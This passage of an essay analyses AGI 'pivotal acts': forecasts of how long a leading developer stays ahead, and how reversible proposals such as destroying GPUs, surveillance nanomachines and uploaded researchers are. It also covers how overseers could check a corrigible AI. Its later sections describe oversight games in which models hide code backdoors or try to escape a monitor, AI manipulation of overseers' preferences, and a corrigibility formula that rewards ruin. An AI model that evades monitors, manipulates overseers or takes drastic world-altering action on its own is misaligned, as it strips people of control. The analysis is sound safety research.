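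Another participant in the discussion doubted that an AGI could easily kill everyone, arguing that even a terrible pandemic would spare people who isolated themselves and that armies would guard the food and water. That is some reason to worry less about extinction, but the acute risk period also includes the danger that an AI permanently disempowers the survivors. Byrnes was more sure that researchers need to find out whether a pivotal act is necessary than that it is.

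### Reducing the danger without a single act

The most influential reply to Yudkowsky is *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022). Christiano accepts that catastrophically dangerous AI could arrive soon and without any consensus that it is dangerous. He also agrees that a policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of international cooperation that has often failed in easier cases. But he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided".

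Christiano thinks aligned AIs could shorten the dangerous period in several ways at once, none of which has to end the danger alone. They could speed up alignment research, so that later developers have better methods to copy. They could demonstrate the danger convincingly enough that people become more cautious. They could also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs have already secured the world's servers and do most well-paid online work, a rogue AI will find fewer computers to steal and less money to earn.

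This disagreement comes partly from different forecasts of how AI will develop. In Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI that can design nanotechnology often appears in a world much like the present one. Christiano expects slightly weaker AIs to come first and transform research before anyone reaches that point. By the time a careless developer got there six months later, many capable AIs would be working for people who want to prevent a disaster, so it might not be necessary to stop that developer from starting.

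Christiano's forecast does not remove Byrnes's difficulty, because a defence only works if people allow it to operate. The forecast also doesn't help with a weapon that is cheap to use and impossible to defend against. Christiano says that he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. Readers who already expect gradual progress will find his alternative persuasive, but Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps in ability, and Christiano's list does not settle which of them is right.

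Christiano argues that a company with enough power to restrict the world's computers could impose anything else it liked, so existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be to take over in secret. A successful policy to limit powerful computers would be historically unusual, but he considers it much more likely than Yudkowsky considers human survival. Preferring the forceful route would therefore require extreme confidence that ordinary politics will fail. Critch goes further in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, arguing that merely having a plan to take that route harms the institution that has it.

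### How long a leader's advantage lasts

A leader who is ten years ahead of everyone else can try research, persuasion and treaties before considering anything drastic, but a lead of ten weeks leaves far fewer choices. The most convenient evidence on the size of such leads comes from comparing closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Open-weight models are especially relevant because their developers cannot recall them after release.

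In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its general capability index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements of the lag vary with the skill tested and the model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, October 2026) reports a longer lag in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

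These figures support Yudkowsky's expectation that others would catch up quickly. If anything, the gap is shorter than the two years he allowed. But the figures measure something narrower than a leader's advantage in his scenario.

For one thing, they show how long an open model took to match an older closed model, not how long it will take to match the current best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (Yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody could yet say how long open models would need to reach that score.

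The gap measured by these tests may also be misleading. On private tests, which developers have less chance to prepare for, open models have looked almost twice as far behind as on public ones. Companies sometimes delay releasing stronger models for months, which would make the leader's true advantage longer. But the leader's nearest rival is often another company with a closed model, which may be much closer behind than any open model.

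More importantly, none of these tests measures how close a model is to being able to destroy the world or stop others from doing so. A leader whose AI does most of its research might pull far ahead in four months, or a rival might learn the crucial idea in a week and catch up.

A short lead is also a problem for advocates of the pivotal act. It leaves little time for gradual solutions, but just as little to prepare a drastic one, and an AI only four months ahead of its rivals may not be strong enough to stop them all. Close competition might even make it easier to defend against an attack. Tyre allows that many roughly equal AIs could combine against any one that attacks, provided that they do not collude with each other and that conflict does not favour attackers or the slightly more intelligent side.

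### What would have to be true

For the premise to hold, all of these would have to be true:

1. Several groups become able to build an AI that could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and without some new restraint at least one of them will do it, by accident or on purpose.
2. Other AIs cannot contain the result, or people do not give them the access they would need.
3. Governments do not agree in time on a halt that they can enforce.
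4. No less drastic use of a powerful AI, such as faster alignment research, reduces the danger soon enough.

The first condition is plausible because open models quickly follow closed ones, although that speed would matter less if dangerous AI needed enormous data centres for many years. The second has less support, because it depends on weapons and defences that nobody has built. Byrnes's point about permission is the best reason to take it seriously. The fourth depends largely on whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right about how suddenly AI will improve.

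The third condition is the easiest for people to change, and MIRI's current strategy is to try to make it false by seeking a worldwide shutdown. If governments agreed to one, they might still have to take drastic measures against a country that refused to join. But they could decide on those measures together, and they would not need an AGI powerful enough to overcome everyone else.

If all four conditions hold, nothing less than a drastic act would end the danger, but it does not follow that anyone will be able to carry one out. If the leading developer's AI is too weak to stop rival developers, ordering it to try would expose everyone to the harm of the attempt and leave the danger in place.

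## Which effects of the proposed acts could be undone

Whether anyone could undo the important effects of ending the acute risk period depends a great deal on which act the overseers order the leading developer's AI to carry out, although the third premise is that nobody could. Some of the proposed acts would wreck equipment in every country on Earth, while others start with a document or a series of meetings.

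Three of the proposals come from Harms, who suggests that people might use a corrigible superintelligence to watch the world's computers and stop dangerous projects, to write a guide to building an AI with good values, or to help world leaders reach an agreement. He offers these as rough ideas for others to refine and says he has not thought deeply about which would be best. He also expects overseers to plan much better with a superintelligence helping them balance the ethics and the politics. It would therefore be unfair to treat a flaw in one sketch as a flaw in his whole approach. But each sketch is specific enough to show what people could put right if ordering the AI to carry it out turned out to be a mistake.

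The other examples are older. Yudkowsky's is the destruction of the world's AI chips, and Arbital's are uploaded researchers and more intelligent humans.

### Five kinds of effect

A single act can destroy property, kill people, release dangerous knowledge, provoke other states and put someone in power whom nobody can remove. People can repair some of these effects much more fully than others.

Destroyed property is usually replaceable as long as somebody still has the designs, tools and skills, but nobody can reverse a death. Once a dangerous method has leaked, governments can punish people for using it but cannot make everyone forget it. States may react with a formal protest, which diplomats can resolve in a few weeks, or with a nuclear attack, which could not be undone. The last kind of effect is lock-in, a state of affairs that removes the means of changing it. For example, a ruler whose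 army of robots obeys only him has little to fear from voters, strikers or mutinous soldiers.

An enormous effect can still be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) requires anyone who claims that a loss is irreversible to explain why no realistic way of restoring what people lost would remain. Severe disruption does not meet this standard if people survive with enough of their civilisation, and enough control over their own lives, to recover. The paper is about the loss of humanity's whole future, but the same test works for smaller effects.

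### Destroying the world's AI chips

The best-known proposal is to "burn all GPUs". In his 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI building nanomachines, which are not much bigger than molecules, to destroy every GPU in the world. He considers this needlessly hard to do safely, because the machines would have to move through a complicated physical world without harming anything except chips. He uses it only as a yardstick, and has said that the act he has in mind would be easier to carry out safely but is also far outside ordinary politics.

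The immediate effect would be to stop nearly all training of large AI models. People could reverse that effect, because engineers would still know how to design chips. If the machines left the factories intact, production could restart as soon as the machines were gone.

Chips may be too easy to replace for the act to work. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's views, one reader proposed firing a nuclear weapon at every chip factory, a cruder version that needs no advanced AI. Another participant replied that this would not be pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation. Better algorithms might let somebody run an AGI on the old hardware by then. A defender of the proposal thought a ten-year delay would be well worth it if AI was otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, since researchers would have five to twenty times as long to make it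 safe.

For the effect to last, the machines would have to stay and destroy new chips. One suggestion was to make them extremely hard to eradicate. That would deal with the rebuilding, but it would also stop anyone from correcting a mistake, unless the overseers had built in a way to stop the machines. For example, the danger might turn out to be much smaller than the overseers believed, or the machines might start attacking medical scanners that contain similar chips. Chipmakers would also look for designs that the machines did not recognise, and ordinary processors can do much of the same work. The overseers might then have to ban more and more kinds of computer, which would increasingly harm everyone who depends on them.

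The reactions of states are much more worrying than the lost hardware. A government whose data centres suddenly melted would not know whether this was a safety measure or the start of an invasion, and it might act before anyone could explain. The overseers could pay for new chips but could not bring back people killed in a retaliatory strike. A milder possibility is that the nearest government arrests the developers and takes over their AI for its own purposes. Yudkowsky did not see how anyone would get as far as giving the order, because he expected none of the owners or local governments of the big AI companies to knowingly agree to it.

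### Machines that watch every computer

Harms proposes that the overseers first ask a corrigible superintelligence to identify every source of catastrophic risk, including other AIs, nuclear weapons, pandemics and asteroids. It would then devise the least invasive remedy for each major one. For other AIs, one possible remedy he imagines is airborne nanomachines that find all the world's computers and build extra hardware to track what each one is doing. The hardware would melt any computer on which somebody started building a powerful new AI. To protect people's privacy, a temporary copy of the superintelligence would look at the data, decide whether to melt the computer and then erase itself.

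For readers who doubt that such nanomachines are possible, Harms substitutes a fleet of ordinary-sized robots. The robots would track computer parts, mostly at the factories that make them, and overcome military resistance if necessary. He mentions nanomachines mainly to suggest that advanced engineering could make the job less violent than people might expect.

This would destroy far less than burning every GPU. Most computers would keep working, and anyone who lost one to a false alarm could buy another. It would be harder to find out why the false alarm happened, because the copy that made the decision would no longer exist. The overseers would probably want to keep some sealed record of its reasons, even if that meant less privacy.

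Installing the system is the most dangerous stage. Every government would discover somebody else's hardware monitoring its military computers, and robots with orders to overcome resistance might have to fight a war. Once the system was running, however, the overseers could tell the AI to switch it off, and a corrigible AI would do so, which is a clear advantage over machines that nobody can get rid of.

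### Switching the machines off again

The machines can be built with an off switch, but finding a good time to use it is much harder. They are there to stop people from building an AI that could kill everyone. Turning them off lets people start building one again, so the system is hard to reverse in practice.

Suppose, for illustration, the overseers think that without the machines there would be a one in a thousand chance each year of an AI killing all eight billion people. That comes to eight million expected deaths a year. By this reckoning, they should leave the machines on unless the machines do more harm than that, and they will probably reach the same answer each following year. The system can become permanent through a series of sensible decisions to keep it a little longer, without anyone deciding that it should be permanent.

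Waiting can also make the danger worse. *The Dangers of AGI*, a 2026 post, suggests that five more years of progress in chips could let a laptop run an AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, one of the strongest models of early 2026. If the ban covered only dangerous training runs and chips kept improving for twenty years, many more people could build something lethal when the ban ended than when it began. The overseers could also freeze chip development, but they would then control a much larger part of the economy.

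How much this matters depends on the mistake. If the overseers overestimated the danger, they can switch the machines off and nothing terrible will happen. But a successful ban makes that error hard to discover, because nobody can build the AI that would have proved harmless. If the rules are merely too strict, the overseers can relax them gradually, for instance by allowing slightly larger training runs each year and tightening the limit again if something looks wrong.

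The situation is much worse if the wrong people control the system, because they have no reason to switch it off and nobody else can. Everyone outside that small group is locked in from the first day, even if its members could easily switch the system off.

If people use the extra years to learn how to build AI safely, the machines will have little left to prevent and the overseers can remove them. The ban would then be temporary, as in Arbital's "nice case". But if the research fails, the overseers will face the same choice as before, and by then everyone may have better chips.

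### Researchers at ten thousand times normal speed

Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers would not need to touch anyone else's computers. A participant in one online discussion said he usually thought about pivotal acts of this kind. An aligned AGI would help people create fast uploads, and the uploads would then work out how to build a fully aligned AI, without physically interfering with anybody. By the time he wrote this, however, he thought international agreements to ban dangerous technology were a better path.

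The overseers could pause the simulation, save it and restart it later, which makes this act look very recoverable. But deleting the simulation may amount to killing the uploads if they are people, and Arbital's plan depends on their thinking as people do. If the scan destroys the original brain, the volunteers also cannot return to their old lives.

At 10,000 times normal speed, one day outside the simulation is about 27 years inside it. Overseers who checked every morning would meet researchers who had lived through most of a career since the last check and might want very different things. The overseers could avoid this by pausing the simulation whenever nobody was watching, or by running it more slowly. At a hundred times normal speed, the researchers would still have about two years to work every week.

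Knowledge is harder to control. Arbital also lists existential catastrophes, one of which begins with a complete, detailed scan of a human brain. Researchers use the scan to work out how the brain computes, and somebody quickly builds a brain-like AI that does not share human values. The scans needed for the uploads might therefore help somebody cause the disaster that the uploads are supposed to prevent. Careful overseers would keep the scans secret, but they could not take them back after a leak.

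The researchers would still have to decide what to do once they have an answer. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, uses uploading as an example of a pivotal act that does not directly give anyone great power. He adds that every pivotal act he knows of still has to end in some powerful controlling structure, because preventing every dangerous AI takes a great deal of control over the world. So the upload may be easy to stop, but it only postpones a more drastic decision.

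A powerful controlling structure can be reversible. Mayer counts a global institution that regulates AI effectively as a pivotal act, and governments could give such an institution a limited term, a court of appeal and a budget they have to renew. An AI that had already disarmed every government would be much harder to remove.

### More intelligent people

Arbital sets such a high bar for enhancing human intelligence that a widely used gene therapy giving everyone an IQ of at least 120 is only a borderline case. An expensive treatment that added about five points and did not work reliably on people who were already very clever would not count.

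Enhancement doesn't require breaking anything or taking control of territory from any government. Doctors can also treat a few volunteers and watch them for years before treating more, and this small trial would work much like the full program. If something goes wrong, they can stop, but they may not be able to restore the people they have already treated, and some side effects might appear only after decades. If the treatment changes embryos, the children will not have agreed to it and may pass the changes on to their own children.

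The method would be hard to contain once it worked. One funder has given $20,000 towards an open-source tool that estimates a person's intelligence from a home genetic test. The funder expects the estimates to mean almost nothing, but if a much better tool were released as open source, nobody could withdraw it. Other countries would probably copy a treatment that worked, which might lead to an uncomfortable race but would also make it harder for one group to keep the advantage to itself.

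The slow pace gives people time to notice mistakes and respond to them, as long as no other developer builds a dangerous AI first.

### A guide, and the AI that people build from it

In Harms's second idea, which he calls "less-spooky", the overseers ask the corrigible AI to write a comprehensive guide to building a different AI that is robustly good by human standards. They then follow the guide with the corrigible AI's help. The result is a sovereign AI, which acts on its own values without waiting for orders. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a sovereign that wants what humanity would want after thinking the matter through. People could let such an AI shape the whole future even though it would not accept any human attempt to stop it.

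Writing the guide is easier to undo than building the sovereign, because the guide is only a document. The overseers can lock it away, show it to philosophers, debate it for ten years or destroy it. At this stage, the only obvious way it could do lasting harm is if it leaked.

By contrast, the sovereign's designers intend it to be permanent. If they get its values right, permanence is a benefit, because people with great power often become corrupt and a good AI could protect everyone from that. If they make a subtle error, they have deliberately given up the means of correcting it, which is the risk corrigibility is supposed to avoid. Yudkowsky thinks human values are far too complicated for anyone to get right on the first attempt.

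The guide also depends on whether a corrigible AI would be good at moral philosophy. One reader of Harms doubted this and pointed him to *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*. The post suggests that training an AI to be aligned may lead it to suppress reasoning that casts doubt on whether it should align with humans, or to hide its doubts. It describes a similar conflict between corrigibility and competence in philosophy and strategy. An AI that avoids certain thoughts about values would be poorly suited to writing a guide to which values are good.

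Harms replied that he had put surveillance and a ban ahead of the guide for closely related reasons. He said people need plans they can be confident in even while they are so lost about ethics. This is a good reason, because people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that an AI should not kill everyone, whereas the guide requires somebody to settle what a good future is. The ban also leaves people alive and able to keep debating that question.

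But following Harms's ranking and choosing surveillance first would increase the risk of an immediate war. Unlike a guide kept in a safe, a fleet of machines spreading across a country's territory would give its government a reason to go to war. The overseers would be accepting that risk to avoid making a permanent error about values. Whether they should depends partly on how much consent they could get from governments beforehand.

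### Talks among world leaders

Harms's third idea is for the AI to guide good conversations between world leaders until they genuinely agree on how to protect the world through ordinary legislation. Everyone would then have time to work out what they want from the future. Many governments would have to act, so this is hardly a single act by one actor, and it resembles the gradual approach that Critch prefers.

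Leaders can change their minds about an agreement, even one with no end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1987 for an unlimited period. The United States withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia had broken the terms, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by them. States can also replace an agreement without abandoning its purpose. In 1994, the members of an older trade agreement carried its rules into a new one and set up the World Trade Organization to run it.

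If an AI treaty collapsed, the danger would return, just as it would if someone switched off Harms's machines. But many governments would decide whether to keep the treaty, and a country that disliked the terms could negotiate or leave. That would make the treaty easier to correct than a system controlled by five people, but also less reliable.

Talks could still have irreversible effects. Leaders might have to use force against a country that refused to join, and *The Dangers of AGI* points out that enforcing nuclear rules has already led to wars. A briefing that convinced leaders that superintelligence was dangerous might also convince one of them that it was worth having. The leaders also could not easily tell whether they had agreed because the plan was good or because the AI was extremely persuasive.

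### The acts compared

The entries below are rough judgements that assume the AI follows its orders. The guide and the sovereign have separate rows because the overseers could stop after the guide.

| Act | Physical destruction | Deaths | Released knowledge | Reactions of states | Lock-in of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying AI chips | People can rebuild, over years | Irreversible; very many if war follows | Little | Anything from arrests to nuclear war | Little, unless the machines stay |
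| Watching computers and melting some | Owners can replace computers | Irreversible; depends on how much states resist | Little | Anything from protest to war | High; only the overseers can end it, and ending it restores the danger |
| Running uploaded researchers | None | Deleting an upload may be a killing | Nobody can recall leaked brain scans | Rivals may try to seize the project | Depends on what the researchers do next |
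| Enhancing intelligence | None | Possible side effects; trials can limit them | Methods spread and stay known | Other states copy the treatment | Builds up slowly, so others can respond |
| Writing a guide | None | None | Nobody can recall a leaked guide | Mild while it stays a document | None yet |
| Building a sovereign AI | Depends on its values | None, or everyone | Matters little afterwards | States may attack before it is finished | Permanent by design |
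| Talks among leaders | None, unless states enforce by force | None, unless states enforce by force | Leaders learn what the technology can do | States can renegotiate or withdraw | Low; many governments share control |

Ranking the acts in the table requires some idea of how likely each effect is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that people never recover from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an act cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 5%, mostly by preventing catastrophes that people would have recovered from. The share of catastrophes that people cannot recover from then rises from 30% to 60%, but the overall chance of an irreversible catastrophe falls from 6% to 3%. Overseers who looked only at that share would reject the act, even though it halves the risk of an irreversible catastrophe.

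### How much of the third premise survives

The third premise is not true of every proposed act. People can replace chips, pause a simulation, stop a course of treatment, put a guide away and leave a treaty. The premise is true of a sovereign AI, whose makers want it to be permanent, and of deaths in any war that an act sets off. Whether it is true of Harms's monitoring system depends on whether people solve the alignment problem while the machines are running, and on who controls the switch.

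A weaker version of the premise is much harder to deny. An act ends the acute risk period only for as long as its effects last, so the effects must be difficult for a reckless developer to undo. If only the overseers can undo them, they can still correct their own mistakes, but everyone else depends on their judgment. Governments could share the power to undo them, as they do under a treaty, but then they have to keep agreeing. Building a sovereign removes the need for continued agreement but also the chance to correct mistakes.

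Overseers can also break some acts into stages. They can read the guide before building anything from it, and let the uploaded researchers finish before deciding whether to follow their advice. Each pause delays the irreversible step and gives careful overseers another chance to find an error. But working in stages takes time. The acts that could stop a rival within weeks are the ones most likely to start a war, while enhancement and diplomacy may take years. The third premise is therefore most accurate when the overseers have the least time.

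Corrigibility helps least with the reactions of states, because a corrigible AI can stop or reverse its own actions but not anyone else's. Overseers who order it to start melting chips at nine o'clock can stop it at noon, but they can't recall missiles that another government launched in response at ten.

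## What overseers can still check before an act they cannot undo

If nobody can undo an order, the overseers have to find any mistake in it before the AI starts. A corrigible AI normally gives them plenty of time, because it is reluctant to do anything drastic. But overseers who order a pivotal act have to tell it to set that reluctance aside.

### Lifting the default against drastic action

Harms compares a corrigible AI's permissions to a whitelist, a list of allowed actions with everything else forbidden. The AI starts by assuming that actions are bad, and its overseers gradually approve particular ones. Harms told a reader that, by default, "all actions with large changes to the world are bad". The AI would try to put its overseers in a position to cure cancer if they chose to, but it would not cure cancer on its own initiative, even if it were certain that they wanted a cure.

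This default protects overseers from dangers they haven't thought of. If they ask the AI to get through a maze, it may turn left or right, or even build a jetpack and fly over the walls, but it won't blow up the maze without asking, even if nobody told it not to.

A pivotal act is a large change to the world by definition, so overseers who want one must add it to the whitelist. This is consistent with Harms's default, which covers what the AI does without orders, but in practice it removes a safeguard. Normally, either the AI's reluctance or the overseers' judgement can prevent a drastic mistake. Once the overseers approve a pivotal act, only their judgement is left, on the order where a mistake would do the most damage.

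How much caution overseers give up depends on how they word the order. "Stop every dangerous AI project" could permit almost anything. An order to cut the power to forty named data centres on a particular night permits much less, and the AI would still ask before cutting power to any others. A narrow order prevents many side effects, but it doesn't help if shutting down those forty data centres is a mistake.

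One of Harms's readers wanted to train the AI to keep its impact low and to accept shutdown, as goals separate from corrigibility. The reader worried that an AI trained only for corrigibility might kill somebody's parents because doing so somehow made it more corrigible. Harms opposes extra goals because the AI might sacrifice some corrigibility for them, for example by deceiving its overseers to keep its impact low. Another participant suggested giving the AI these limits as standing orders instead. That avoids the competing goals, but overseers can cancel a standing order, and they probably will when they decide to go ahead with a pivotal act.

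### Wrong forecasts

The overseers might order the AI to disable a rival's data centres, expecting the rival's government to assume a power failure. The government might instead conclude that an enemy has attacked, and launch missiles in response.

The AI can help a lot with this kind of mistake, because it concerns facts and the AI may know far more of them than the overseers do. It could simulate how the power cut would spread and discover that a hospital shares a line with one of the data centres. Engineers understand power grids well enough to make such a simulation reliable, but nobody understands nearly as well how a few frightened leaders would react to an unprecedented event. If a simulation is built on the false assumption that they would telephone before shooting, running it repeatedly won't correct the error.

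The overseers could also carry out the order in stages, disabling one data centre and then waiting. If they expected a quiet investigation and saw a military alert, they would learn their forecast was wrong before disabling the other thirty-nine. But a trial would reveal the plan, and a calm reaction to one failure would be weak evidence that the reaction to forty would also be calm.

A plan with stages needs points at which people can safely stop. Harms imagines a spaceship whose AI is repairing the life-support system when the captain tells it to shut down. If it obeyed instantly, the crew might die, so it explains the problem and offers to put the system back together first. A pivotal act could also have moments when stopping is dangerous. Halfway through, the rival might have lost enough data centres to want revenge but kept enough to build the dangerous AI anyway. Stopping then could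 be worse than either finishing or never starting. Overseers should ask the AI to identify these moments in advance, so that they can make their last decision about whether to continue before reaching one.

Telling the AI to have as little impact as possible leaves fewer things to go wrong, but it does not limit how other people react. For example, a government could go to war over a single damaged radar station.

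### Checking an AI that knows more than its overseers

Overseers who use these checks still rely heavily on the AI's own explanations, and they may not be able to tell whether the explanations are right. Harms compares the AI's position to his own if he tried to be corrigible to a preschooler. Even if Harms sincerely wanted correction, the child could not really check his plans. Harms would mostly do nothing, or keep the child safe, and he might spend days discussing a decision he could otherwise make in minutes. He thinks disaster would be inevitable if the child demanded a series of high-stakes decisions too quickly for him to explain the options.

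Harms expects a corrigible AI to slow down to a speed that its overseers can follow. He hopes that a few inventions or actions will be enough to end the acute risk period, which would leave time to examine each one. But he thinks there is perhaps a 25% chance that people will need the AI to work too fast for a wise team to verify its work, or on problems too complex for them to do so. He thinks this becomes more likely as more groups get AGI.

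*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how well weaker language models can supervise stronger ones. It uses four games in which one side, the Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to stop the Houdini.

In Mafia, five villagers act as Guards and try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, two Houdinis defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a Guard decides which is right without seeing the source material. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program that otherwise works normally, and the Guard inspects the code for anything suspicious. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company while the Guard plays the company's monitor. After five simulated months, a third model decides whether the AI escaped.

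Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. The researchers rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini, and compared both ratings with its general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

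Some of the results are encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved the Guards more than the Houdinis, and in Debate and Wargames it hardly improved the Houdinis at all. The Houdinis gained more only in Backdoor Code, where the more capable models produced more faults that worked but did not hide them any better. Even there, the strongest Houdinis won only about half of their games against the weakest Guards.

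A weak supervisor could oversee a much stronger AI through a chain, by checking a slightly stronger AI that then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, however, so extra links can make oversight less reliable. Suppose that Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are equally good at a game, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill. A Guard checking a Houdini 400 points above it succeeds 9% of the time. With one model in between, each check spans 200 points and succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time. A chain helps when the task already favours the supervisor. If the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage, for example, a direct check succeeds 50% of the time and the two-link chain 58%.

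Engels and colleagues estimated that, with a general gap of 400 points and the best number of links, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time in Debate. They calculated these figures from trends in the games and did not run the chains. They expect oversight to succeed even less often against stronger systems.

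These are poor odds for anyone planning an irreversible act, but the Houdinis were trying to win, whereas a corrigible AI would try to help and would point out the weakest step in its plan. The figures therefore don't estimate how often overseers would miss an honest error. They are more useful for judging what would happen if the AI turned out to be less corrigible than its overseers believed. Even then they are rough, because the models deceived only when prompted to and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. The model running Wargames also kept inventing the same scientist for the AI to manipulate, Dr Anya Sharma, who appeared in 12% of the games.

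Debate is the closest of the four to an independent review. Before a pivotal act, overseers could ask one AI to argue for the plan and another to argue against it. On three of the four sets of questions that Engels and colleagues used, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained little or nothing. On the fourth, ability made little difference for judges or debaters. A persuasive AI may therefore do less harm when an equally able opponent answers it. But the researchers warn that advanced debaters might cooperate against the judge. Two copies of the same model might also honestly share a false belief.

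The AI could also change what its overseers want. One of Harms's readers imagined images that altered the preferences of anyone who saw them. The AI ought to regard these people as victims of manipulation, but it might treat their new wishes as an ordinary change of mind. Its developers could not use tests to find out which view it would take, because it would behave the same either way until it was clever enough to make the images. Ordinary conversation raises a milder version of the problem. If the AI knows arguments for several different conclusions, and each would convince its overseers, it could determine what they conclude by choosing which argument to present. Harms called manipulation the "thorniest issue" in understanding corrigibility, and his own attempt to address it "half-baked". Overseers could reduce the danger by asking people who have never spoken to the AI to review the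 plan.

### When the AI is only nearly corrigible

In his October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms described an AI that was 99% corrigible but cared 1% about making paperclips. When Wiblin asked how anyone would know which part would win, Harms said, "You don't." He also said that almost nobody had tested his approach in practice.

Harms originally hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help its developers remove its remaining flaws. He pictured an imperfect system moving towards true corrigibility as people corrected it, like a ball rolling into a basin. A year after publishing the proposal, he withdrew the image, saying it made the work look easier than it was likely to be. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, had convinced him. Two systems can behave almost equally corrigibly but be very different inside. Developers might have to build a new system to get from one to the other,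 and such a large change could introduce new flaws. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion between the two men, Gillen doubted that Harms's approach would make an early superintelligence behave any better.

Harms also came to expect that developers would fix every flaw they could see long before the AI was reliably corrigible. He compares them to engineers who replace parts in a grinding engine until the noise stops, though the fault may still be there. The engineers can find out by running the engine, but testing a superintelligence that way could be fatal. With a good theory of engines, they would know what else to measure, such as exhaust gases, but nobody has such a theory of minds.

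Rehearsals of a pivotal act have the same weakness. The overseers can fix every problem that appears until no more appear, but they cannot be sure the rehearsals include whatever will go wrong during the act itself.

### Badly stated goals

Even with accurate forecasts and an AI that does as it is told, overseers can approve a goal whose wording does not capture what they want. Harms accidentally provided a very clear example. He tried to define corrigibility mathematically by having the AI maximise a person's power, which he defined as how much better things turn out, according to some set of values, when the person acts on those values than when they act on other ones. In simplified form, the AI maximises the average of

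v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))

v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn at random from those a person might hold. The function f gives the world that the AI creates. Its first input is what the person really wants, and its second is what their action suggests they want. Putting v in front of f means scoring that world by v. The first term measures how well the AI serves v when somebody asks for v, and the second measures how well v fares when somebody asks for v′ and really wants it.

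Harms expected the AI to maximise this by doing whatever people asked, but it might not. Suppose a person is equally likely to want gardens or concert halls. Getting the right one scores 10, the wrong one 4, and a ruined world 0. An obedient AI gets 10 − 4 = 6 when v and v′ differ and 0 when they are the same, so it averages 3.

The formula can also favor a dangerous AI. Suppose an AI obeys people only when they ask for something they don't really want, and ruins the world when a request matches the person's real wishes. If v and v′ differ, the first term is still 10 because the request in that term does not match the person's wishes, but the second falls to 0 because the request in that term does. This AI scores 10 when the values differ and 0 when they are the same, which averages 5, so the formula ranks it above the obedient AI. In practice it would ruin the world, because people usually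 ask for what they want.

Harms found the mistake in his formula himself, after publication, while working through a toy problem at someone else's request. None of the other researchers who read his work seems to have noticed it, and as far as he knew, nobody else at MIRI had seriously checked the mathematics. Dropping the formula's second term removes the reward for ruining things, but the AI might then respond to an unclear request by doing whatever suits most values, which could mean gathering power until the person explained what they meant. He recommends keeping the formula only as a warning.

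A small simulation could have caught this error, since two kinds of building were enough to expose it. An independent review could also have caught it, but nobody did one. The most useful check may be a description of the plan in ordinary words, because overseers would reject a plan to ruin the world even if the formula behind it looked reasonable. Overseers are therefore safer approving particular steps than approving a goal and letting the AI choose the steps.

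Staged execution is less dependable here because a badly stated goal may do no harm until the AI has enough power to exploit it. An instruction to minimise impact can also be badly stated. If an AI is told to melt a thousand computers and keep all other changes small, it might try to suppress the protests that follow. The overseers would have to specify whether they count protests as a side effect to prevent or as other people's reasonable response.

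### Wrong judgements of what is good

Suppose the overseers run Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers until the work is finished, then order the AI to delete them to save electricity. If deleting them amounts to killing fifty people, a better forecast would not have prevented it, because the overseers already knew what would happen and were wrong about whether it mattered.

In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*, Wei Dai expects errors of this kind. Philosophers have not settled what values are or whether morality is objective, so Dai thinks a competent person or AI should be very uncertain about both. Dai also considers humans poor at philosophy and strategy, so a corrigible AI would often have to accept "correction" from people who were wrong about very important matters.

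Dai advises anyone this uncertain to build up useful resources and avoid possible moral catastrophes until people understand morality better. Overseers can follow part of this advice by choosing acts that settle as few moral questions as possible, such as saving and pausing the uploads instead of deleting them. Staged execution and low-impact instructions are more useful here than any forecast, because they give people time to change their minds. But few choices are completely neutral, and overseers who leave fifty uploaded people paused for a century have also decided something about what they owe them.

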